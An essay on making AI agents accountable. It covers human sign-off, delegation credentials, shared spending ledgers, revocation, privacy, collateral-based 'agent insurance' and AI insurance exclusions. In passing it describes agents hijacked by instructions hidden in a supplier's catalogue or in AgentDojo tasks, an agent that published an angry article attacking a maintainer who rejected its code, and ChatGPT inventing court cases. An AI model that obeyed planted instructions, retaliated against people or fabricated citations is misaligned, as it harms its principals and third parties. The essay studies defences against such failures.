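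One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, and they had to take over after the sensors had failed. An inspector who approves an agent's findings all day is in a similar position, because the work gives them little practice in the skill they would need to catch a bad one.

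Nobody has to sign, so it isn't unfair to hold people to what they sign without looking. A Linux contributor who can't defend a patch can choose not to submit it, and a notary can turn away a suspicious client. This argument fits *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York lawyer signed a court filing that relied on a colleague's research. The colleague had used ChatGPT, which invented several of the cases cited. The signer could have discovered this in minutes by looking up the cases. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000.

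The reply is much weaker for an employee who has to approve 200 statements by the end of the day. Refusing one means explaining the delay to a manager, and refusing 150 because there was no time to read them could mean losing the job to someone who signs faster. The option of refusing justifies blaming the signer only if the signer has enough time, access to the measurements behind the agent's conclusion, and some protection when a refusal holds up a shipment. Otherwise, the employer should bear the blame, since it set the pace.

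An employer can test whether its signers use their power to refuse. Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a passenger's bag to check whether the screener notices. The manufacturer could likewise add ten batches of seals it knows are bad to the queue each month and count how many its inspector stops. If the inspector approves all ten, the water company is relying on the agent alone, even though the inspector signs the statement.

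## Credentials that tie an agent to a responsible person

A purchasing director who has no time to read every order can instead sign one document in advance that sets out what the agent may buy. Companies have long done this for employees, with letters of authority and spending limits on company cards. The digital version is a delegation credential, a signed record of who authorised an agent, what it may do, and when that authority ends. If the manufacturer's agent sends one with its order for seals, the supplier can check whether the manufacturer allowed the purchase.

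### How a digital signature works

A digital signature uses two linked keys, which are very large numbers that a program generates together. The director keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a document, the director's software combines the document with the private key to produce a signature that fits only that document. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature and document match. If somebody later changes a $50,000 limit in the document to $500,000, the check fails, and nobody can feasibly make a new valid signature without the private key.

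A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not who that person was. An impostor could generate a pair of keys, publish the public one under the director's name, and sign documents that pass the check. The supplier needs someone it trusts to vouch that the key is the director's. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an issuer vouches for a claim by signing a credential, a holder keeps the credential, and a verifier checks it before dealing with the holder.

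### From the director's login to the supplier's check

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, designed a delegation credential that builds on OpenID Connect, a standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. For the seals, it would work roughly like this:

1. The director logs in to an identity provider, a service that both companies trust. The provider issues a signed token that identifies the director.
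2. The director registers the purchasing agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of what it can and can't do.
3. The director signs a third token, the grant. It refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when the grant expires, and where to check whether the director has cancelled it.
4. The agent sends the supplier its $40,000 order along with the tokens.
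5. The supplier's software checks the signatures, compares the order with the grant, and asks whether the grant is still in force.

The grant might let the agent buy pump parts, spend up to $50,000 in total before March 31, and pass some of this authority on to other agents.

Many companies skip these steps. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared keys, and the rest let them use credentials meant for people. If an agent logs in with the director's password, nobody can later tell which of them placed an order. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that the problem is harder to fix for consumers' agents, because the merchant doesn't control how customers set them up.

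The login in the first step also confirms only the director's identity, not the director's authority to spend $50,000 of the company's money. A junior buyer with a limit of $10,000 could sign a grant for $50,000, and every signature would be valid. The software company ChainIT wants to close this gap with a company record of who may authorise what, which the system checks for each transaction. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Without such a record, the supplier might still win by arguing that the manufacturer had given the buyer apparent authority, but collecting payment that way could require a lawyer.

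Cancelling a grant, or revoking it, works only if the supplier finds out. Suppose the supplier downloads a list of cancelled grants at noon and relies on it for an hour. The director cancels the agent's grant at 12:05, the agent sends its order at 12:40, and the supplier accepts it. Blackburn and colleagues would accept an order only if

current time − time of the last status list ≤ maximum age

and would set the maximum age according to the risk. A small payment to a familiar supplier could rely on an older list, while a large payment to a new one would need a live check. Another option is to issue grants that expire within a day, which shortens the period in which a cancelled grant can do damage. Somebody then has to renew the grant every morning, and if software does this automatically, it must also learn of the cancellation.

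### What the main proposals let a stranger check

The earliest of the main proposals concerns identity more than authority. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system (roughly, each chat session). The ID would contain a unique identifier and information about the instance, or links to it, such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance history.

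In one of the paper's scenarios, a malfunctioning agent floods several online forums with spam. Each forum could block it, but it would then move on to others. If it carried an ID, all the forums could report the same agent to the company running it, which could shut it down. This is useful after something goes wrong, but the seal supplier couldn't tell from an ID alone that anybody had agreed to buy seals.

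Chan and colleagues also note that an attacker could alter an ID on its way to the supplier, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and signatures deal with the first two attacks. Preventing the third requires tying the ID to each message the agent sends.

South and colleagues, who include Chan, add the signed grant. Google's Agent Payments Protocol goes further by tying the customer's authorisation to the transaction. The customer signs a "mandate", and a hash links it to what the agent buys. In the version Google published in September 2025, a customer could approve an exact basket or, if they wouldn't be there for the purchase, sign conditions such as a maximum price. Approving an exact basket leaves the agent almost no discretion, but a customer who signs conditions can still be unhappy with a purchase that meets all of them.

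Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the narrower purpose of authenticating agents to merchants, so that a shop can distinguish a recognised shopping agent from an anonymous bot. It could address Amazon's complaint that assistants browse without identifying themselves, but not Amazon's objection to dealing with them at all.

ChainIT's design authorises one exact payment at a time. The system computes a hash from the payer, the payee, the amount, the destination account and other details. If someone changes the destination account after a director has approved the payment, the hash no longer matches and the payment stops. The AI agent can propose a payment but never holds the keys to the account. Ordinary software evaluates the proposal and issues a credential that works once and expires within minutes. The payment goes through only if ten conditions hold, including that the credential is valid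 and unused.

Blackburn and colleagues illustrate this with a procurement agent that may spend $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month. It pays a regular vendor's $3,800 invoice on its own, but two people must approve a $50,000 payment to a new vendor. The paper comes from the company selling the system and offers this scenario as evidence rather than a trial. It concedes that banks' existing systems don't generally accept ChainIT's credentials, so each payment network would need some kind of adapter.

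| Proposal | What a relying party can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' IDs | Which agent it is dealing with, and that agent's history | Whether anybody authorised the purchase |
| South and colleagues' delegation tokens | Who authorised the agent, for what and until when | Whether that person may commit the company |
| Google's mandates | That the customer approved the purchase or its conditions | Whether the conditions captured what the customer wanted |
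| Visa's protocol | That the agent is a recognised one | Whether it is following the customer's instructions |
| ChainIT's protocol | That the company currently authorises one exact payment | Whether banks and suppliers will adopt it |

All of these need permissions precise enough for a computer to check. A director would find it easiest to write "buy what we need for the repairs, but nothing extravagant". A language model could probably follow that most of the time, but the supplier's software couldn't tell whether $40,000 of seals was extravagant. South and colleagues consider natural language too ambiguous to serve as the only safeguard. They propose having a model translate the instruction into formal rules, which the director reviews before they take effect. Ordinary software can then enforce the rules even if someone tricks the agent.

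The director might also approve a bad translation without reading it closely. Asking for approval at every step would make this more likely, because people learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving. South and colleagues therefore reserve approval requests for unusual or sensitive actions and leave routine ones to the rules.

### Twelve valid purchases that exceed the limit

Suppose the manufacturer needs parts for a large repair job. Its purchasing agent, which has a limit of $50,000, creates twelve sub-agents, one for each type of part, and authorises each to spend $5,000. Every sub-agent spends the full amount with a different supplier. Each supplier finds that the signatures are valid, the sub-agent's grant is narrower than the purchasing agent's, and the order is within it. Yet together the sub-agents have spent $60,000, which is $10,000 over the purchasing agent's limit.

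The purchasing agent exceeded its limit when it handed out authority, before anyone had bought anything. None of the suppliers could have noticed, because none could see the other eleven orders. The manufacturer would probably owe every supplier, since each order was within the authority its supplier was entitled to rely on.

The simplest remedy is to require the smaller limits to add up to no more than the larger one, which would give each sub-agent about $4,167. This is safe, but if three sub-agents find nothing to buy, $12,500 sits unused while a fourth can't afford a $4,500 motor.

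A shared ledger avoids this. Before placing an order, a sub-agent asks the ledger to reserve the money, and the ledger agrees only if

a ≤ L − S − R

where a is the amount requested, L is the overall limit, S is what the sub-agents have already spent, and R is what the ledger has reserved for purchases still in progress.

| Request for $5,000 | Available beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | $50,000 | Reserved |
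| Second | $45,000 | Reserved |
| Tenth | $5,000 | Reserved |
| Eleventh | $0 | Refused |
| Twelfth | $0 | Refused |

If the first supplier turns out to have no stock, the ledger releases its $5,000 and the eleventh sub-agent can try again.

The ledger has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. In an example from Blackburn and colleagues, two requests for $4,000 each arrive at the same time, with $5,000 left in the monthly budget. A system that read the balance for both requests before updating it would approve $8,000. Their ledger handles one request at a time, so it reserves $4,000 for the first and refuses the second.

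A payment system might also stop responding halfway through a purchase, leaving it unclear whether the money has gone. Releasing the reserved money could let the sub-agents overspend, and trying again could pay the supplier twice. The safe course is to keep the money reserved until a person or program finds out what happened.

The ledger protects the manufacturer only if a sub-agent can't buy without a reservation. ChainIT's design ensures this for payments, because the payment system won't release money without the single-use credential. But the supplier of the seals gives 30 days' credit, so the manufacturer owes the money well before it pays. For purchases on credit, the supplier would have to ask for proof of a reservation before accepting the order. The manufacturer can require this in its supply contracts, and should probably also state in every grant that an order without a reservation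 isn't authorised.

A ledger of money also won't catch two sub-agents buying the same motor, as long as both purchases fit the budget.

### Long chains of delegation

Each of the twelve suppliers had to check a chain with two links, from the director to the purchasing agent and from that agent to a sub-agent. Real chains can be longer. A sub-agent might ask a freight company's agent to arrange delivery, and that agent might ask another to book a lorry. The lorry firm would need to confirm that every signature was valid, that no grant was wider than the one before it, and that no grant had expired or been cancelled. If the director cancelled the purchasing agent's grant, every later grant should lapse, but a firm that checked only the last link would miss the cancellation.

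Otsuka and colleagues found that no standard in use can verify chains like this. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act for a user on another service, handles a single link well but wasn't designed for several. They consider the lack of such a standard the main gap in accountability for agents' actions.

Part of the difficulty is deciding whether one grant is narrower than another. This is trivial for sums of money but much harder for tasks. "Arrange urgent repairs" may sound like part of "keep the pumps running", but it could include hiring a fitter, signing a safety form or renting a crane, and the director may have meant to allow only some of these.

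Agents that work across companies pose a further problem, because there may be no identity provider that both companies trust. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials, which an agent can carry with it and a stranger can check without going through a central provider. But the tools for renewing and cancelling these credentials are less mature than those for ordinary logins. SpruceID, a company that builds them, urged NIST to compare this approach with OAuth for agents that work across organisations. SpruceID has a commercial interest in the result, but the comparison would be worth making anyway.

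Standards bodies are working on all of this but have not yet agreed on one design. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) listed delegated authority among the field's complex long-term questions. More than a year later, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) found so many proposals that two independent ones were both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other has gone to the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. A third effort, AIMS, belongs to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the AIMS draft in April, it combined existing standards, but its security sections were not yet written. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the IETF's recent meeting in San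 Francisco also included a session on tracing delegation.

### NIST's unfinished project

In February 2026, NIST asked for comments on a possible project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how companies should issue and revoke its keys, and how to handle acts "on behalf of" someone. They also asked about non-repudiation, or linking an act to a human's authorisation firmly enough that the human can't later deny it. The project would use commercial products to build examples in a laboratory, and would publish a practical guide.

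NIST limited the first phase to agents inside an organisation and left out agents from untrusted outside sources. This is a reasonable start, because a company can control its own agents and see what they do. But the seal supplier's problem is that the agent comes from outside, so even a finished guide might help the manufacturer far more than the supplier.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's August post used them to list familiar bad habits, such as sharing passwords with agents, leaving long-lived keys in unprotected files, and giving agents much broader access than they need. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) summarises responses to a separate NIST request about agent security, in which companies including Okta and Cloudflare wanted unique credentials,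 limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Responding to the same request, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned that today's identity systems are still maturing and cannot provide control as fine as people and agents expect.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series of posts in October. In mid-November the project was still "Soliciting Comments", according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI). The centre had published a summary of the comments and was accepting more on a rolling basis. Galluzzo still described the laboratory demonstration as planned. NIST therefore has no guide yet that a supplier could ask its customers to follow. Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August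 that the US government also had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own agents, as reported in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Stolen credentials and hijacked agents

Many of today's access tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copies one from a log file can use it as the agent would. The usual defence is to tie the token to a key that never leaves the agent's computer and to require a fresh signature from that key with every request. A copied token is then useless by itself. NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens in September. Tight limits also help. A thief who steals both the purchasing agent's grant and its key can spend at most what remains of the $50,000, if suppliers check the ledger.

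These measures don't stop someone from hijacking the agent. If a dishonest supplier hides an instruction in a product catalogue and the agent obeys it, the agent will sign the resulting order with its own key, and every check will succeed. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also acknowledge that an attacker could compromise the company issuing the credentials, and might then be able to create valid grants for anyone.

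Ramil and colleagues consider a different trick, in which an agent's owner registers a safe model and later swaps in another one. They would record a fingerprint of the registered model and compare the agent's later behaviour with it. This could catch a crude swap. But an honest owner's agent also behaves differently when its provider updates the model or its tasks change, so a sensitive check would probably raise many false alarms.

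Better credentials also make theft more costly for their holders. Without any credential, the manufacturer can plausibly say that a fraudster used its name. But if it has agreed with the supplier that any order signed with a certain key counts as its own, as the Model Law permits, it may have to pay for orders that a thief signed. Chan and colleagues worry that innocent users will be falsely accused and lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed. They recommend that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive evidence. A supply contract could similarly protect the manufacturer by making it responsible for a stolen key only until it reports the theft.

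### What a valid credential proves

If every check succeeds, the supplier knows that somebody with the director's key authorised this agent to spend up to $50,000 on pump parts, and hadn't cancelled the grant when the supplier last checked. It also knows which company to invoice. That is most of what a supplier of seals wants. The $50,000 limit would also have stopped the mistaken order for 20,000 seals, which came to $400,000.

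A credential doesn't show that the agent understood the job. An order for 2,000 seals of the wrong size would still go through, since it costs the same $40,000 as the right ones. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. Nor does a credential stop an authorised director from believing a fake invoice and approving it.

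The gap is wider for the inspection statement. A grant that let the agent issue such statements would work like a company seal, showing who should answer for a statement but not whether it was true. Chan and colleagues likewise distinguish verifiable information from accurate information. They note that by April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it. An ID could have linked securely to that document and still given readers outdated information.

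A credential can better guard against false statements if it lists what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal as if it were the doctor. The agent can read only text, so it ignores a specialist's video assessment and suggests a diagnosis without it. The doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the agent's credential had listed the limitation, the portal could have referred the video to a person. The water company could likewise reject a statement about pressure resistance from an agent whose credential lists a camera but no pressure gauge. Somebody still has to describe the agent honestly, and the manufacturer has a motive not to mention that the gauge is missing.

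A bankrupt manufacturer can sign a valid grant, so a supplier worried about payment also needs a deposit, a bond or insurance.

### The cost to privacy

The more a credential reveals about the person behind an agent, the easier it is to hold that person responsible and to track them. Chan and colleagues show how an agent's identifier could expose its user even if it contains no name. Websites could record where an agent had been, much as they use cookies to track people. The times and details of its activities might be enough to identify the user. The company running the agent might also keep a list matching identifiers to customers, which hackers could steal or a government could demand.

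Agents may reveal more than browsers do, because people give them whole tasks. If someone's agent compares divorce lawyers, looks for a flat for one and asks about a joint bank account, anyone who can link the three requests learns a good deal about that person. Advertisers or political campaigns could then try to influence the agent instead of the person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to pick out particular agents and their users.

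Selective disclosure avoids some of this by letting a holder prove one fact from a credential without showing the rest. The supplier could learn that the manufacturer authorised the order without learning the director's name. For a private customer, an identity provider could keep the name and release it only under a court order. The shop wouldn't know who the buyer was, but would know that it could trace them if necessary. This moves the risk to the provider, whose database of names would be a very attractive target for hackers.

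Checking for cancelled grants creates a similar conflict. If the supplier asks the identity provider about the manufacturer's grant before every sale, the provider learns about all the manufacturer's purchases. The supplier could instead download a list covering thousands of grants, so that the provider can't tell which one the supplier is checking, but the list may be out of date by the time the order arrives.

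Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified where an agent makes large payments or contacts people. They don't want IDs to be compulsory everywhere, and they think agents without them should still have access to services, perhaps with a limit on requests. A shop could ask for a credential only at the checkout, so that any agent can look at prices. But companies may ask for more than they need. A news site could demand an ID to read an article because the data is valuable, and most users would probably agree without thinking, as they do with cookies.

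Compulsory IDs could also shut out people who run an agent on their own computer, because no company would issue them one. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automatic service, modelled on Let's Encrypt, that could give any agent an identifier nobody else could forge. Like a basic web certificate, the identifier would reveal little about who was behind the agent, or whether anyone was. That would be enough for a site that publishes train times, but a supplier about to ship $40,000 worth of seals on credit would need to know more.

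## Bonds, collateral and insurance

A supplier that ships $40,000 worth of seals on credit needs a customer that can pay, and a credential shows only who the customer is. If somebody set money aside before the agent acted, the supplier could collect it without proving that anyone was at fault. This would provide the ability to pay, which is the part of accountability that an agent most plainly lacks. It might also make broken promises and false statements rarer, depending on whose money it is and how often breaches are discovered.

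### Who pays first and who bears the loss

A bond is money or a guarantee that someone puts up in advance and forfeits to the injured party if they break a stated promise. The simplest kind is posted collateral, where the manufacturer deposits $40,000 of its own money with someone the supplier trusts. With a surety bond, a bank or insurer (the surety) guarantees the manufacturer's debt. If the manufacturer doesn't pay, the surety pays the supplier and can then recover the money from the manufacturer. With liability insurance, the manufacturer pays a premium and the insurer bears the loss.

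| Arrangement | Who pays the injured party first | Who bears the final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Posted collateral | Whoever holds the deposit | The manufacturer |
| Surety bond | The surety | The manufacturer, or the surety if the manufacturer can't repay it |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer, apart from any deductible that the manufacturer pays |

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists how various industries deal with such risks. For construction, it names the surety as the party that bears the remaining risk when a builder doesn't finish a job. In practice, the surety loses only what it can't recover from the builder, so it behaves much like a lender and checks the builder's accounts before signing.

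For the order, the supplier would want collateral or a surety bond, because liability policies don't normally cover an unpaid invoice. Insurance suits the inspection statement better. If the statement is false, the water company could lose $500,000, possibly a year or more after the agent signed it, and few manufacturers could afford to lock up that much for every batch. An insurer can cover hundreds of manufacturers with far less money than they would have to lock up in total, provided that their pumps don't all fail in the same year.

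### How Verifiable Agent Insurance works

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a working system of posted collateral for AI agents. The word "insurance" is slightly misleading, since the provider's own deposit pays the claims and nobody pools risks. The system is meant to improve on what customers get now. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from mid-2025 capped each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, and a customer who complains may need logs that only the provider has.

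The deposit sits in a smart contract, a program that holds money and releases it according to fixed rules. The program runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain so that no single party can alter it. A provider that loses a claim therefore can't refuse to pay while the deposit lasts. Suppose a provider supplies the manufacturer's purchasing agent and promises that the agent will pay only approved suppliers.

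1. The provider writes the promise as a rule that a program can check, here a list of approved suppliers. It sets a payout for breaking the rule, say 0.1 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain). The contract stores a hash of the rule, so the provider can't quietly change it later.
2. The provider deposits a reserve of, say, 1 ETH.
3. As the agent works, recording software notes each tool it uses, the details of the request and the result. After every entry, the software sends the manufacturer a signed fingerprint of the whole record so far. If anyone later edits or deletes an entry, the fingerprints won't match.
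4. The manufacturer notices a payment to an unapproved supplier. It files a challenge and posts a small bond, and the contract sets aside 0.1 ETH from the reserve.
5. The provider has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier, which compares it with the fingerprints and runs the rule.
6. If the agent broke the rule, the contract pays the manufacturer 0.1 ETH and returns its bond. Otherwise the 0.1 ETH goes back into the reserve and the provider keeps the bond.

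A provider that sends no record, or one that doesn't match, automatically loses the claim. The deposit therefore compensates people and also gives the provider a reason to account for what its agent did.

All this depends on the provider installing the recording software properly. Hua and colleagues assume that the provider does so, and that the agent can't tamper with the software or invent the customer's approval.

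The system also suits the manufacturer much better than the water company. Only someone registered for a session can make a claim, and the right to challenge normally ends 30 days after the session's final record. The water company took no part in the inspection and might not discover a faulty seal until the following winter. The manufacturer could register the water company as a claimant and allow two years for challenges, but would then have to keep the reserve locked up that long.

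### Why the rule must be one that a program can check

Hua and colleagues contrast a rule against sending money to a particular account with a rule against sending money to people the customer doesn't like. A program can check a list of payments against the first rule and always get the same answer, but applying the second takes someone's judgement. If a human referee had to interpret each promise, the parties would face the same slow, disputable process the system is meant to replace.

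The five kinds of rule in the prototype are all fairly mechanical. They require permission before destructive actions, keep the agent within a set scope, restrict whom it may pay and how much, restrict who may receive its messages, and limit how often it may act. One real incident the team considered didn't fit these rules. An agent had published an angry article about a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The record could show the article's text, but no rule of this kind could determine whether it was defamatory.

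The system is also limited to what the record contains. If an agent deletes files by typing a command into a general-purpose terminal, the record will show the command but not which files it removed. A rule could require the customer to approve the exact command, but it couldn't check what the command did.

A workable rule for the inspection statement would be that the agent signs only if the gauge has stored 2,000 measurements for that batch, all within tolerance. This would catch an agent that signed while its camera or gauge was offline, which is probably the most important failure to catch. It wouldn't catch a badly calibrated gauge. A promise that the agent will "inspect the seals competently" is closer to what the water company wants, but no program could settle a claim under it.

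### What the system catches

The team tested the system on recorded runs from three collections of tasks, and 709 of the runs contained at least one violation. It then improved the records in two of the collections. In the customer service tasks, for example, the agent got a tool for requesting permission, so the customer's answer was recorded as a separate entry instead of a remark in the chat.

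| Tasks | Runs with violations | Caught with original records | Caught with better records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, travel and office work, with hidden instructions from an attacker (AgentDojo) | 427 | 93.4% | Not retested |
| Customer service for an airline and a shop (τ³-bench) | 274 | 17.9% | 59.9% |
| Office work (ClawsBench) | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Most of the violations came from AgentDojo, where the attacker typically wanted the agent to send money or data somewhere it shouldn't. A list of permitted recipients easily catches these violations. The second row is more relevant to a company whose agent handles refunds.

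The system also reported violations in 6.7% of the clean runs with the original records and 7.4% with the better ones. In one run, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to the user's wife and gave her address, which wasn't on the official list of recipients. The system counted the email as a violation, so a provider would have had to pay even though the agent had followed the user's instructions. Some of the supposed errors may be mistakes in the labels for the second and third collections, which came from a vote among three language models. The vote matched the judgment of human reviewers on 51 of 60 runs.

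### When the payout deters a breach

Suppose the payout is $1,000 and the customer challenges every violation. The provider's expected penalty for a violation is then

0.636 × $1,000 = $636

with the original records, and $798 with the better ones. A payout deters a deliberate breach only if the provider would gain less than this. If skipping a required approval saved the provider $700, breaking the promise would be profitable with the original records and unprofitable with the better ones. To deter a breach worth $40,000, the payout would have to exceed about $63,000 or $50,000.

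The real penalty would often be lower. If customers noticed and challenged only half the violations, it would fall to $318 or $399. At the original detection rate for customer service, it would be $179 even if customers challenged every violation. Each promise also pays out only once per session, so an agent can break the same rule again in that session without costing the provider anything extra.

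False alarms also weaken the incentive to keep promises. If customers challenged every run, including clean ones, a provider that kept all its promises would still lose about $67 per run, and breaking them would cost it only $569 more.

Most violations are probably mistakes, which threatening an agent can't deter, but the penalty still affects how much the provider spends on preventing them. An extra safety check that prevented one violation in every 100 sessions would save the provider an average of $6.36 per session with the original records. The provider would buy the check at $5 a session but not at $7, even if each violation cost its customers $20,000.

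### When the reserve runs out

A reserve of 1 ETH with payouts of 0.1 ETH covers ten claims. That may be enough if violations are rare and unrelated, but copies of an agent share the same faults. Suppose the provider releases an update that makes the agent ignore the list of approved suppliers, and 500 customers each file a valid claim, for a total of 50 ETH. The contract pays the first ten customers, and the other 490 wait until somebody adds money to the reserve, which may never happen.

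The shortfall also weakens deterrence. If the provider walks away, it loses 1 ETH for 500 violations, or 0.002 ETH each, which is a fiftieth of the advertised penalty. Customers can check the reserve before starting a session, but they can't see how many other people are about to claim. Hua and colleagues also point out that a dishonest provider could trigger violations in its own sessions and pay the reserve back to itself before any real customer filed a claim. It could do this only once, and would lose its reputation.

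*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a similar limit in simulations of a design called Recourse. Each bond was ten times the maximum payout, which fully covered up to eight simultaneous failures but not 16.

Recourse tries to repair the damage before paying for it. If an agent deletes too many rows from a database, the system first restores a backup, then pays the customer for the rows it couldn't recover and the time the database was down. In the simulation, this roughly halved the harm customers had to bear, compared with a system that only made repairs. An ordinary escrow company applying the same payout rules did exactly as well. The blockchain is therefore useful mainly to parties that don't trust anyone to hold the money. A manufacturer and a supplier that share a bank may not need it.

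Bindschaedler and colleagues also let claimants in the simulation exaggerate their losses with nobody checking the claims, and uncompensated harm rose fivefold. Somebody has to be paid to examine claims, which is part of what insurers do.

### Adding an underwriter

*Quantifying Trust* proposes a standard with different protections for two kinds of job. If the customer risks only the agent's fee, as when an agent prepares a slide presentation, an escrow account holds the fee until someone has checked the work. If the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result, the customer can also buy protection from an underwriter, a company that takes on risk for payment. The underwriter may require the agent's provider to post collateral.

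In the paper's example, a customer wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. The underwriter charges a $0.20 premium and requires $1 in collateral from the provider. If the agent loses the $10 and the policy covers it in full, the customer receives $1 from the provider's collateral and $9 from the underwriter. The customer also gets the $2 fee back. At that premium, the underwriter loses money if more than about one job in 45 goes wrong.

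If the provider refuses to post collateral, the customer can go ahead without protection only if a human, and not just the assistant acting for the customer, explicitly accepts the risk.

The paper tests the idea on 5,000 simulated jobs. When the premium equalled the underwriter's expected loss, customers' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost money. Adding 10% to the premium made the underwriter profitable. Doubling the premium cut the share of jobs for which customers bought protection from 45% to 13%, and customers' losses fell by only 24%. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, because the simulated failure rates aren't based on real agents. Some of the reduction in losses came from risky jobs that never went ahead because the provider wouldn't post collateral.

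*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes that an insurer, which may itself be an AI agent, post the whole stake. The working agent would pay a premium and perhaps a deductible, and give the insurer access to its private logs. An insurer that covers many agents can specialise in reading such logs, and the agent does not have to publish its customers' data to prove that it behaved well. One specialist could test whether strangers can trick the agent, and another could check its spending limits.

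Hu and Chen prove that honesty is the agent's best choice under certain conditions. The insurer's stake must be at least as large as the customer's loss, and

deductible + value of future business > gain from misbehaving

Suppose an agent could gain $5,000 by cheating and has a deductible of $1,000. It will stay honest if its future business is worth more than $4,000. An agent that can easily return under a new name has little future business to lose, so its deductible would have to be close to the full $5,000.

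The proof assumes that the judge of a dispute never makes a mistake. If the judge caught only 63.6% of violations, as the Carnegie Mellon system did with its original records, the deductible and future business together would have to be worth about $7,900. These incentives, like any penalty for an agent's actions, also have to affect the people who control the agent.

### What insurers cover now

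Until recently, the manufacturer could reasonably assume that its ordinary business insurance would pay if a false inspection statement led to flooding at the pumping station, because most policies didn't mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls this unstated cover "silent AI" and compares it with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers ended up paying for hacking losses they had never priced.

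In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most American business liability policies build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The narrower form CG 40 48, reproduced in ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), removes only cover for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. A flooded pumping station is property damage, so the first form could exclude the manufacturer's claim but the second would not.

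CG 40 47 might not apply. The seals leaked because of bad rubber, which the agent failed to notice, so the manufacturer could argue that the damage arose out of the rubber. The insurer would reply that the pumps would never have shipped without the agent's statement. The definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create "content or responses", so it might include an inspection program that answers "pass". Lyons expects many disputes about what the exclusions cover, and gives a very similar example in which a miscalibrated AI vision system passes an entire defective production run.

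*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the ISO exclusion was on thousands of policies by September. By November, AI exclusions were also spreading through policies that cover professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

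*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in March, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that didn't mention AI. The report's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so benefits if businesses worry about their existing cover. Policies that don't mention AI can lead to disputes. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes how a business may blame its agent's developer while the developer blames the business for setting the agent up badly, and their insurers then argue over whose policy should pay.

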